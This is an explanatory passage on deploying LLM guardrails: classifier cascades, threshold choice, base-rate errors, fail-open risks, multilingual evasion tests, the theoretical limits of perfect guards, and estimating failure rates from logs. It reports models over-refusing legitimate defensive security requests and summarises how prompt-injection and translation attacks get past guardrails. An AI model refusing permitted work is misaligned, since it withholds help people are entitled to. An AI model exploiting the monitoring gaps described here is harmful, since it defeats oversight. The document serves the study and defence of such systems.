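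Judging inputs and outputs separately loses information. A reply such as "yes, but use twice as much" could refer to flour or poison, depending on the request. In the January 2026 work, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. It used about 50 percent more compute, so they then looked for ways to reduce that.

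In a cascade, a small classifier screens every exchange and sends only those it flags to a larger, more accurate one. The first stage sent about 10 percent of traffic to the second, and the system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Part of that saving came from an updated version of the larger classifier, which used three times less compute even by itself. The first stage still accounted for about 77 percent of the remaining compute because it had to process everything. In the final system, a probe took over the first-stage screening.

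| System | Cost of checking (first row = 100) | Sent to a second stage | Live traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | None | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | None | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | About 10% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | About 5.5% | 0.050% |

The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because it never refuses anything. At the final system's rates, the probe would escalate 55,000 out of a million legitimate requests. If it refused them itself, all 55,000 would go unanswered, but after the second stage only about 500 do. The other false alarms, about 54,500, only use some extra computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares escalation to referring a case to a manager.

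The second stage can't correct the first stage's misses, because it never receives the exchanges that the first stage let through. If the first stage misses 5 percent of forbidden exchanges, the cascade's false-allow rate is at least 5 percent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set their first stage to flag the vast majority of known bad examples.

The final system ran on live traffic throughout December 2025 in shadow mode, recording its decisions without enforcing them. It flagged 0.05 percent of requests and used less than one-fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1 percent to the computation for Claude Opus 4.

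The saving is impressive, but the flag rate is harder to interpret. The paper compares the final system's 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from 2025, but its own version of the older design flagged only 0.073 percent, so the cascade and the probe can't explain most of the difference. The final system also flagged slightly more than the two before it. The paper defines the 0.05 percent as a share of all requests, including any that the system was right to flag, so it is not a false-block rate, although Anthropic's summary describes it as the refusal rate on harmless requests. Paid testers found 13 serious ways around the separate classifiers in 695,000 attempts and one around the final system in 198,000. These results are encouraging, but the testers found too few bypasses to measure the improvement precisely.

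### Repairing an answer instead of refusing

An output check that rejects a draft leaves the customer without an answer, so some systems try to repair the draft. Verma and colleagues, who work for the company that makes RAIL Guard, tested such repairs on the 426 answers that had scored below 7 out of 10. They allowed up to three attempts with each of three methods.

When the original model started again from scratch, 49.1 percent of the answers reached the required score. When a separate model rewrote the answers using the evaluator's comments, 96.9 percent passed, but their average usefulness rating fell by 22.3 percent, from 4.70 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. When the original model revised its own answers using the comments, the rating did not fall (it was 4.78), but only 60.3 percent passed.

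Much of the gap comes from transparency, accountability and inclusivity, on which nearly every answer failed. When these are excluded, the original model's revisions passed in 86.6 percent of cases and fresh attempts without feedback passed in 79.8 percent. Feedback therefore helped, but much less than it appears to in the headline comparison.

Self-revision can also make answers worse. It failed to bring 169 answers up to the required score and lowered the quality of 21 of them, which is 12.4 percent of the failures and about 5 percent of all answers sent for repair. A deployer should therefore keep the original draft, check the new version, and have a refusal or an employee ready in case neither is good enough.

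The results also depend on the evaluator, a model that commented on answers to guide the repairs and then scored the repaired versions. Verma and colleagues did not check its scores against human judgements. An evaluator without the correct fee could approve a clearer and more polite version of the same wrong answer. Its "accountability" score rewards answers that, for example, cite sources and acknowledge that an AI wrote them, which is not accountability in Bovens's sense.

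### Why layers can fail together

Sharma and colleagues compare their defences to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. This works only if the holes are in different places. Suppose two guardrails each miss 10 percent of forbidden messages. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. In general, for miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation ρ between the misses, the share that gets past both is

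m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

If two guardrails each have a miss rate of 10 percent, the rate at which both miss is 1 percent plus 9 percent times ρ, the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5 percent, so the second guardrail stops less than half of what the first one missed. At a correlation of 1, it stops nothing extra.

Guardrails are more likely to miss the same things when they have something in common. Two classifiers may have learned from examples in the same few languages. A model that checks its own replies, which Red Hat's manual permits, may repeat the misunderstanding that produced the error. The bank's assistant and its output check both relied on the old fee table. If the policy omits a subject, every layer built on it will let that subject through.

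Combining guardrails that use different techniques can help. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, even though all were trained on similar examples. Combining the probe with a classifier also gave the best protection. The researchers chose the weights for each combination using the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well.

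Adding a different technique does not always catch more leaks, though. In the SafeGPT tests on personal data, pattern matching caught two thirds of the leaks, and adding a program that recognises names did not change that share. A deployer should run all its layers on the same labelled examples and count what gets past every one of them, because multiplying the separate miss rates will usually make the system look safer than it is.

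### When a guardrail times out

Layers that run on the same server can all fail at once if it is overloaded. When a guardrail doesn't respond in time, the system can fail open, which lets the item through unchecked, or fail closed, which holds it back. Failing open increases the miss rate by the largest factor for guardrails that normally miss very little. If a guardrail that normally misses 0.1 percent of forbidden items fails open 1 percent of the time, its overall miss rate rises to about 1.1 percent, eleven times as high. If a month's downtime comes in a single outage, the guardrail checks nothing for about seven hours.

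If a guardrail check fails to run, the system should fail closed for a refund or any other action that is hard to undo, and wait for an employee. For a question about branch opening hours, the bank might reasonably let the assistant answer without the check, or show a prepared answer. Failing closed can also harm customers, such as someone who has just lost a card and can't get through, so the error message should include a telephone number. It should also give a technical fault as the reason, because a customer who reads that the request broke the rules may not try again.

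The log has to keep "passed" separate from "not checked", which software does not always do by default. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24, NeMo Guardrails used to count some unreadable responses from its content-safety check as passes, and one of its services reported a pass when it couldn't run the requested checks. The new version returns errors in these cases and stops a streamed reply if the output check fails. In its newer engine, it also distinguishes a policy block from a breakdown. For one outside scanning service, the deployer can choose whether a failure lets content through (failing open) or blocks it (failing closed). At a bank, the people responsible for refunds should make that choice before the first outage, because otherwise the programmer's default will apply.

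## Guardrail errors and the limits of perfect enforcement

A guardrail that never times out still makes mistakes. It can block allowed messages or let forbidden ones through, and changing its threshold usually reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. When forbidden messages are rare, even a very accurate guardrail can be wrong about most of what it blocks. For some policies, no engineering could eliminate both kinds of error.

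### Choosing a threshold

Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which its users can treat as either safe or unsafe. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for regional varieties of language, tests Qwen3Guard in both modes. The strict mode counts "controversial" prompts as unsafe, which should catch more harmful prompts but also flag more harmless ones. The loose mode counts only prompts labelled "unsafe" as unsafe.

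Guardrails that calculate a score allow a finer choice. Let p be the probability that a message breaks the policy, B the cost of blocking a legitimate message and A the cost of allowing a forbidden one. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)B and allowing has an expected cost of pA, so the bank should block when

p > B / (A + B).

If a false allow is 99 times as bad as a false block, the threshold for blocking should be 0.01. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two errors are equally bad, which is unlikely. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) report that some people keep the default of 0.50 without checking whether it works for their task.

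The harms from false blocks and false allows are hard to compare because they fall on different people. A false block may stop a bank customer from reporting a stolen card. A false allow may let a stranger trick the assistant into revealing a customer's balance, even if that customer has never used the chat. If the bank counts only its own losses, it may balance the two errors badly, since a blocked customer may give up while a leak can lead to a lawsuit.

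Deployers can switch guardrails as well as move the threshold. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) concludes that greater safety inevitably involves a trade-off, but a better guardrail can reduce one type of error without increasing the other. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Llama-Guard and ShieldGemma both blocked more than 98 percent of harmful medical queries, but Llama-Guard also blocked 6.4 percent of harmless ones, compared with 1.3 percent for ShieldGemma. OpenAI's moderation service blocked almost no harmless queries but caught just 46 percent of the harmful ones. A deployer should therefore compare several guardrails before tuning one.

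### When most blocks are wrong

Suppose a service receives 10 million messages a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is forbidden. That makes 1,000 forbidden messages and 9,999,000 legitimate ones. The service's guardrail catches 95 percent of the forbidden messages.

| | False-block rate of 0.5% | False-block rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden messages blocked | 950 | 950 |
| Legitimate messages blocked | 49,995 | About 5,000 |
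| Share of blocks that are right | About 2% | About 16% |

In general, if π is the prevalence of forbidden messages, r the share of them that the guardrail catches and f the false-block rate, the share of blocks that are right is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Catching more forbidden messages barely raises the share of blocks that are correct. If the guardrail with the 0.5 percent false-block rate caught all 1,000, only about 2 percent of its blocks would be correct. For half of its blocks to be correct, the false-block rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. A rate of 0.05 percent is realistic for some policies, since Anthropic's latest published classifiers flagged that share of live traffic in total.

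An ordinary test may not reveal the problem. If half of the test messages are forbidden, more than 99 percent of the same guardrail's blocks will be correct, even with a false-block rate of 0.5 percent. A classifier's scores can mislead in the same way. If they are accurate probabilities for an equal mix of forbidden and legitimate messages, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a probability of only about 1 percent in live traffic with 1 forbidden message in 10,000. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because the guardrail classifies about 99.5 percent of all messages correctly, but one that blocked nothing would classify about 99.99 percent correctly.

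### Account penalties and human review

If a company suspended the account behind every blocked message, and each block came from a different person, it would suspend almost 50,000 innocent people a day at the 0.5 percent rate, along with 950 who had broken the policy.

Waiting for several blocks before punishing a user helps less than one might expect. At a false-block rate of 0.5 percent, someone who sends 300 legitimate messages a month will average 1.5 false blocks, and the chance of three or more is about 19 percent if the errors are independent. At a rate of 0.05 percent, that chance falls to about 1 in 2,000. But the errors often aren't independent, because people ask about the same things repeatedly. A nurse who regularly asks about overdoses could reach three false blocks in a week. A block is enough reason to withhold one answer, but someone should read the conversation before the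 company punishes the user.

But reviewing all 50,945 daily blocks at one minute per message would take about 850 hours, or the full shifts of 106 people. Reviewers would clear about 53 legitimate messages for each forbidden one they found, and might begin to clear messages out of habit. The lower false-block rate would reduce the work to about 100 hours.

A second guardrail could shorten the queue. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 900 forbidden messages and 250 legitimate ones in the queue, so 78 percent would be violations. In practice the share would probably be lower, because guardrails tend to make similar mistakes. The company would also have to decide what to do with messages that only the first guardrail flagged.

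### How error rates change with the test

A guardrail's catch rate, 95 percent in this example, varies with the test. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B caught 85 percent of a curated set of violations, with a false-block rate of 9 percent. On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads, it caught 54 percent, with a false-block rate of 10 percent. A classifier for harmful content may miss an instruction to send money to the wrong account because the instruction need not contain anything offensive. In Young's *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the same guardrail caught only 22 percent of harmful prompts, though it blocked fewer than 3 percent of harmless ones.

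Young, of the University of Nevada Las Vegas, tested ten guardrails on 1,445 prompts, 145 of them new. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it scored 91 percent on the published prompts and only 34 percent on the new ones. The comparison is not quite fair, because nearly all the new prompts called for a block, while more than a third of the published ones were harmless. Still, the figures imply a similar fall among harmful prompts alone, from about 90 percent to about a third. The published prompts may have been in the guardrail's training data. Young also wrote the new prompts in styles likely to get through, so the result supports testing on unpublished examples more than it supports any ranking of guardrails.

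The language of a request can matter too. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guardrails that decide whether an agent may take its next step. The researchers work for the security company Kontext, and none of the 19 is its product. They took 1,220 labelled steps from AgentDojo's banking, travel and office tasks and translated only the user's request. As a control, they changed only the spacing to measure how often verdicts changed without translation. The table shows five of the guardrails.

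| Guardrail | False-block rate in English | False-allow rate in English | Largest clear increase in errors after translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 2.3% | None |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (three languages only) | 7.2% | 1.2% | None |
| TS-Guard, built for agents | 7.1% | 10.8% | False blocks up 3.6 points in German |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 33.8% | 2.3% | False blocks up 5.0 points in Amharic |
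| Nemotron Nano 9B | 17.2% | 46.0% | False allows up 7.4 points in Amharic |

Models with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more legitimate steps after translation, while every clear rise in missed attacks occurred in a model with fewer than 10 billion. Some individual requests showed much larger changes than the averages. TS-Guard blocked 12 percent of the steps that followed an English request for a highly rated hotel in Paris, but 92 percent when the request was in Turkish.

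Gemini 3.8 Flash was stable because its verdicts on this test evidently didn't depend on the user's request. They stayed the same when the researchers removed the request altogether. This is slightly worrying because a bank's guardrail sometimes does have to take the request into account, since the same transfer can be legitimate if the customer requested it and a theft otherwise. The test also contained only 58 different requests, and the results for Swahili and Amharic are less certain because nobody on the team could read either language.

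In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a test for Mozilla.ai, Pakzad and Nissani also translated the policy. Three models answered 30 questions about asylum in English and in Farsi, giving 180 answers, and three guardrails judged each answer under an English policy and a Farsi one with the same meaning. Glider's score differed between the two policies by at least two points on a five-point scale for 78 answers. GPT-5-nano changed its pass or fail verdict for about 27, though some of these changes may have been random. FlowJudge made such a change for only 3, but it may have been consistent only because it approved almost everything. The sample was small, and one of the researchers supplied all the human ratings. Other languages have similar problems. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, all the model families scored highest in English.

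The asylum questions also show why a general policy can be inadequate. Seemingly harmless advice, such as contacting one's embassy, can endanger someone who has fled that government. Some answers contained factual claims that the guardrails couldn't check. The three models gave inconsistent deadlines for appealing a rejected asylum claim in Italy, but FlowJudge still rated an answer factual and fully compliant.

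Pakzad and Nissani (2026) later let guardrails search the web in a trial with 35 participants, described in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*. 90 percent of the verdicts were the same with and without tools. This doesn't show that searching is useless, because one of the guardrail models used its tools in only about one in five runs, and in at least one case a search revealed an error that the version without tools had missed.

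### Why one score is not enough

Many comparisons use the F1 score, which combines the share of forbidden items caught with the share of blocks that are correct. If 90 percent of the test prompts are harmful, a guardrail that blocks everything gets an F1 score of about 95 out of 100. This can distort real comparisons. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a guardrail developer's own evaluation, reports that a competitor scored 96.0 on the XSafety benchmark despite blocking every harmless prompt.

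Guardrails that detect harm about equally well can also differ greatly in how often they block harmless prompts. In *Exstill* (2026), another developer's test of its own guardrail, the guardrail scored within one point of Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B at detecting harm but flagged fewer than half as many harmless prompts. It still flagged 9.8 percent of them.

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) compared 18 guardrails in English and Chinese. The researchers, from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, used the majority vote of three language models for most of their labels. PolyGuard-8B had the highest F1 score on prompts, with a false-allow rate of 9.6 percent and a false-block rate of 9.1 percent. In the service with 10 million messages a day, that false-block rate would mean about 910,000 wrong blocks a day, or roughly 1,000 for each right one.

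Wu and colleagues also asked the guardrails to quote the passage that justified each verdict. Even the best one scored only 12 to 15 out of 100 for agreement with the labelled evidence. A blocked customer can't rely on the guardrail to identify which words broke the rule, so the bank needs an employee who can.

### When no guardrail can be perfect

Better engineering should improve many of these figures, but whether it could ever remove both errors depends on the policy, as Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They treat a policy as the set of all forbidden outputs, and the policy is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, for any text and in finite time, whether the text belongs to the set. They prove that if a language model can output any finite string, a computable guard (a computer program that always reaches a verdict) can be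 free of errors exactly when the policy is decidable.

For one half of the proof, an algorithm that decides the policy can itself serve as the guard. For the other half, suppose there is a perfect guard that reads a prompt and an output. To find out whether some text is forbidden, we can try all possible prompts and random choices in a fixed order until the model produces that text. The search must eventually succeed because the model can output anything. We then give the guard the prompt and the text. Its verdict is correct by assumption, so this procedure decides the policy. Therefore, if no algorithm can decide the policy, there can be no perfect guard.

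Fixing individual mistakes doesn't remove this limit. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could add a list of exceptions and make it perfect. For an undecidable policy, every guard must therefore be wrong about infinitely many possible outputs. A guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable because a program can search the text for each phrase, but a ban on programs that would ever delete a customer's records is undecidable. Suppose an instruction to delete the records is added to the end of any otherwise harmless program. The new program violates the ban exactly if the original one eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so no algorithm can enforce the ban perfectly. Amer and colleagues acknowledge that several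 of their results are close to earlier ones of this kind.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not apply directly to a chatbot whose answers have a maximum length. Such a chatbot has a finite number of possible answers, so a perfect guard exists in principle, as a table with a verdict for each one. The table would be impractical to build because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ sequences of 1,000 tokens, and somebody would still have to find the right verdicts.

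The theorem also doesn't set a minimum average error, because a guard could be wrong about infinitely many strings that almost never occur. Amer and colleagues show that, for any policy, any pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some guard blocks everything forbidden and keeps its chance of blocking a permitted output below that rate. It approves a long but finite list of permitted outputs and blocks the rest. There is no general method for compiling that list under an undecidable policy, but the theorem is no excuse for a guardrail that wrongly blocks a third of legitimate steps.

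A low average error rate may not help against an attacker who looks for the cases a guardrail gets wrong. If one use in a million is an attack, one attack in ten succeeds and each success costs $100,000, the expected loss is at least one cent per use. At 10 million uses a day, that is at least $100,000 a day, even if the guardrail handles every other use correctly.

Exact control is possible for some actions. A monitor can stop a program before it performs a forbidden action, provided that the monitor checks every action and can block each one. It doesn't have to predict what the program will do later. The bank could enforce a limit on refunds this way, including a daily total, if every payment has to pass through the same software. The monitor would enforce the limit perfectly but couldn't determine whether the customer was owed the money. The problem described by the theorem also returns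 if the forbidden action is handing over a harmful program, because the monitor then has to determine whether the program is harmful before delivering it.

### The cost of blocking useful information

Amer and colleagues argue that false blocks, which a company may treat as the safe kind of error, can themselves cause harm by withholding a warning or a remedy. They add that a policy may even suppress the criticism that would expose its flaws. Their examples are hypothetical, but there is evidence that safety measures can obstruct people who protect others.

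*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from an authorised competition in defending computer systems. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a legitimate request if it contained security-sensitive terms. Explaining that the work was authorised made refusals more likely, and models refused the most critical defensive tasks most often. The models themselves refused these requests, but a separate guardrail that reacts to alarming words could cause the same problem. Such refusals may delay an honest defender in the middle of an attack, and attackers can try to get around them.

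False blocks are a safety problem as well as an inconvenience. A company may still be right to accept many of them for instructions that could help someone kill thousands of people. It should then estimate which legitimate users it is turning away and offer them another route, such as access after a credential check.

### Writing down tolerated errors

Amer and colleagues propose that when a violation is defined by an output's meaning or effect, a policy should set a tolerated error rate instead of requiring that a system "never" produce such output. The policy should also state which use and which adversary the rate applies to, and who reviews the mistakes. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't compel anyone to adopt this proposal. The measured error rates are a stronger reason for adopting it, since current guardrails make errors even where a perfect one could exist.

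For its input check, the bank might write that it tolerates 1 false block per 2,000 legitimate messages and 1 false allow per 20 forbidden ones in ordinary English messages. It could set a separate limit for testers who have two days to find a way past the check, and make the head of complaints responsible for disputed blocks. This would at least show the trade-off to the people who approve the policy. If the service handled 10 million messages a day, they would be accepting about 5,000 false blocks daily.

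One objection is that the bank could treat a tolerated error rate as permission to stop improving, or as a defence when somebody gets hurt. The policy can prevent some of this by requiring the bank to correct every error it finds and compensate the people affected, even if the total stays within the limit. The bank must also be able to measure the rate, which is difficult when forbidden messages are rare. If only 1 message in 10,000 is forbidden, a random sample of 10,000 contains one on average, far too few to check a false-allow rate of 1 in 20.

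An attacker may also do something that nobody foresaw when the policy was written, so meeting the limit against the stated adversary doesn't guarantee meeting it against others. An overall error rate can hide a small group that fares badly, so the bank should set a limit for each language it offers.

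## Recording live use and estimating how often the system fails

A bank that has set a limit on its assistant's errors has to check whether the assistant stays within it. To do this, the bank needs to record live traffic and have people or another language model judge a sample of the conversations. When it estimates the error rate, it has to account for how it chose the sample and for the judges' mistakes.

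### What to record about each request

An investigator usually starts with one bad answer and works backwards. The table shows which parts of the record help.

| Record | What an investigator can establish from it |
|---|---|
| Time and conversation number | The order of events, and which versions were live |
| Model requested, model that answered, and settings such as temperature | Whether the failure began with an update or a switch to another model |
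| Versions of the instructions, the policy and each guardrail | Which rule applied at the time |
| Retrieved passages and their versions | Whether the answer came from a wrong page |
| Each guardrail's score, threshold and decision, including "not checked" | Whether a guardrail missed the problem or never ran |
| Tool calls, with their details, permissions and results | What the system did, and on whose authority |
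| Approvals and corrections by employees | Who could have stopped it |
| The reply as sent, and the outcome | Whether the customer saw the error and lost money |

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) considers a bank whose chatbot helps with mortgages. To trace a bad answer, the bank needs to know the model version, the prompt template, the settings, and how it had set the switches that control a gradual rollout. If the bank was trying new instructions on a tenth of its customers that day, it can't tell from the date alone which instructions produced the answer.

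The model that responds may not be the one the software requested. Anthropic, for example, switches some flagged requests to a weaker model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for software logs, therefore has separate fields for the requested model and the one that responded. It also warns that the provider's name in a log may be wrong, because software can reach several companies' models through the same interface.

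Agents need fuller records because they act as well as write. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), a company's agent sends an email, and the recipient reports the next day that it disclosed confidential information. Under the paper's five conditions for a defensible audit, the auditor must be able to recover the agent's actions, cover its whole life cycle, check the actions against a policy, attribute responsibility and trust that nobody has altered the evidence. The paper calls a system that meets such conditions auditable, and uses "accountability" only for an auditor's ability to determine whether the system complied and who was responsible. This definition is weaker than Bovens's because it doesn't require anyone to face consequences.

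The outcome is often the hardest field to fill in. Software can record the other fields within seconds, but a complaint or a reversed refund may appear weeks later in a different system. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logs as a barrier to monitoring. The bank can reduce the problem by giving the chat, the refund and the complaint the same reference number.

### Why a block rate is not an error rate

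The easiest figure to calculate from a log is the block rate, the share of messages that a guardrail blocks. On the imaginary day with 1,000 messages, the bank's input check blocked 64, so its block rate was 6.4 percent. That figure includes the 45 correct blocks but not the 5 forbidden messages that got through.

Changes in the block rate are also ambiguous. Suppose it falls to 4.2 percent, or 42 of 1,000 messages. Customers may have sent only 25 forbidden messages instead of 50, with the guardrail working as before. It would then block 22 or 23 of them, along with 19 or 20 legitimate messages, and let two or three forbidden ones through. Or attackers may have found a new wording, so that the guardrail catches only 46 percent of the 50 forbidden messages instead of 90 percent. It would then block 23 forbidden messages and 19 legitimate ones, and let 27 forbidden ones through. Someone has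 to examine messages that the guardrail allowed to tell the two cases apart.

Counting complaints is not enough to estimate how often a system fails, because many people never complain. Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, measures the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. This share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026).

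### What practitioners told NIST

There is no settled method for any of this. For NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sorted monitoring into six categories, and the table adds examples for the bank.

| Category | Question | Example for the bank |
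|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of fee answers that are wrong |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Outages and slow replies |
| Human factors | Is it clear to people, and of high quality? | Whether customers know how to reach an employee |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Attempts to get another customer's data |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Missing legal warnings |
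| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people flourish? | Whether customers who use it take on more debt |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and security made up a smaller share. This suggests that researchers have somewhat neglected how people interact with these systems.

Standards have basic gaps, and participants were often unsure what to measure or what to do when a measurement looked abnormal. Deployers cannot see much of the model's data and workings, and developers often don't know how deployers use the model. Companies also have little incentive to monitor or report incidents, because customers may not pay for monitoring, competitors are in a hurry, and a company may gain nothing by reporting an incident. Companies also struggle to hire or train people who know what to monitor.

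The report collects workshop participants' views, so it doesn't show how common each problem is. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) has since helped fill part of the gap in standards. It recommends, among other things, that companies validate their monitors and retain evidence. It also defines a near-miss as an event in which an agent could foreseeably have gone out of control but did not. A log should therefore include attempted actions that a guardrail stopped. These practices are voluntary and concern agents that exceed their instructions, not everyday errors such as a wrong fee. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed monitoring and evidence collection as areas for further work.

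Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Random and targeted samples

The bank can estimate how common a failure is by reviewing a random sample of conversations and calculating the share that fail. If failures are rare, the reviewers will spend nearly all their time on good conversations. They will find more failures if they read only suspicious conversations, such as those with a high risk score, but the failure rate in that sample will be much higher than the rate across all conversations.

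A mixed sample can serve both purposes if the bank knows each conversation's chance of selection. Suppose the bank uses a risk score to divide a month's 1 million conversations into 20,000 suspicious and 980,000 ordinary ones, and employees review 1,000 of each.

| Group | Failures among the 1,000 reviewed | Conversations that each reviewed one represents | Estimated failures in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
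| Suspicious | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 980 | 1,960 |

The raw failure rate is 102 out of 2,000, or 5.1 percent. After weighting, it is 3,960 out of 1 million, or about 0.4 percent. In general, if yᵢ is 1 when reviewed conversation i fails and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is its chance of selection, the estimate is

Σ(yᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ(1/pᵢ).

Almost half of the estimated failures come from two conversations. If the reviewers had found four failures in the ordinary group, the estimate would have been about 0.6 percent. If they had found none, the group could still have contained nearly 3,000 failures, by the 3/n rule. A purely random sample of 2,000 would give about the same precision here, but the bank would have about 8 failures to learn from instead of 102.

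Dobi and colleagues have used a finer version of this method at Pinterest every day for more than a year. An item's chance of selection depends on its number of views C and its risk score s, according to the weight

w = C^ν (s^γ + ε).

In production, the exponents ν and γ are both 1. The small constant ε gives even items with very low scores some chance of selection, because weighting cannot account for items that have no chance of being selected. The resulting samples contain 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

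Favouring risky items too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation with samples of 10,000, raising γ, which controls the strength of this preference, from 0 to 1 narrowed the 95 percent interval by about 46 percent. At γ = 4, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few low-score items had very large weights. Deterioration in the risk score had a much smaller effect, widening the interval by up to 63 percent. The estimate stayed within 0.3 percent of the true value on average because the weights still matched the items' chances of selection.

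The bank must also choose what to count. Pinterest counts views, so an item matters more when more people see it. The bank could count a chatbot's failures per message, conversation or customer, and the three rates can differ widely if a few customers have most of the bad conversations.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

Reading conversations takes time, so companies also use graders, which are language models that are given a rule and label conversations as breaking it or not. At Pinterest, a grader's labels cost about 95 percent less than human labels. Graders make mistakes, so the share of conversations they flag is not the failure rate.

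Two numbers describe the mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of failures that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable conversations that it passes. If the true failure rate is θ, the flagged share is

measured rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

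Suppose the grader flags 1.2 percent of 100,000 conversations and has a sensitivity of 90 percent. The result depends heavily on its specificity.

| Specificity | Estimated failure rate | Failures flagged | Acceptable conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 0.78% | 704 | 496 |
| 99% | 0.22% | 202 | 998 |

Lowering specificity by half a percentage point therefore cuts the estimate by more than 70 percent. Sensitivity matters much less here. If it were 80 percent instead of 90, the estimate in the first row would rise only from 0.78 to 0.88 percent. False flags can outnumber correct ones when failures are rare, as with a guardrail's blocks.

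For this reason, Dobi and colleagues write their grader's instructions mainly to avoid false flags. They normally publish the uncorrected figure, but correct it once the false-flag rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the bank's example, the false-flag rate is 0.5 percent and the measured rate is 1.2 percent, a ratio of about four tenths, so the bank should correct its figure.

### How many human labels the estimate needs

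To learn a grader's sensitivity and specificity, the bank has to compare its labels with those of people who have judged the same conversations. A limited number of human labels leaves both quantities uncertain, and this uncertainty carries over to the failure rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its approximate variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ²·s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)².

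- p is the share that the grader flags among n conversations.
- s is the sensitivity, which people's labels for m₁ failures help to estimate.
- c is the specificity, which people's labels for m₀ acceptable conversations help to estimate.
- θ is the corrected failure rate.

Suppose the bank's figures of 90 and 99.5 percent come from 100 failures and 1,000 acceptable conversations. With a small adjustment that Lee and colleagues recommend, the 95 percent interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.1 to 1.2 percent. Having the grader label 1 million conversations instead of 100,000 hardly changes this, but having people label 10,000 acceptable conversations instead of 1,000 narrows the interval to between 0.6 and 1.0 percent. The bank should therefore pay for more human labels before more grading.

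A set of labels large enough for one task can be far too small for another. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. It was correct on 91 of the 94 pairs that humans had labelled dissimilar, a specificity of 96.8 percent. If the bank used that figure with a measured rate of 1.2 percent, the corrected failure rate would be negative. A set of 94 acceptable conversations would also be too small to distinguish a specificity of 99.5 percent from one of 99 percent, because the expected number of false flags is below one in both cases.

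Sometimes people's labels alone give a better estimate. By the condition that Lee and colleagues derive for large, randomly chosen sets of labels, a grader with a specificity of 99.5 percent would reduce the variance of the bank's estimate by only about 9 percent compared with averaging people's labels. At 99 percent, it would make the variance more than five times as high. In tests on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven graders would have beaten human labels alone. A grader can still help the bank find and study individual failures.

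The choice of conversations for labelling matters too, because a set of obvious cases would make the grader look better than it is. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by drawing the set with the same known probabilities as the main sample and weighting it in the same way. Human reviewers also make mistakes. In Dobi and colleagues' tests on two policies, the majority vote of three reviewers scored 3.4 and 2.7 points higher on F1 than a single reviewer. If one hurried employee supplies all the labels, the correction will reproduce that employee's errors.

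### When the correction misleads

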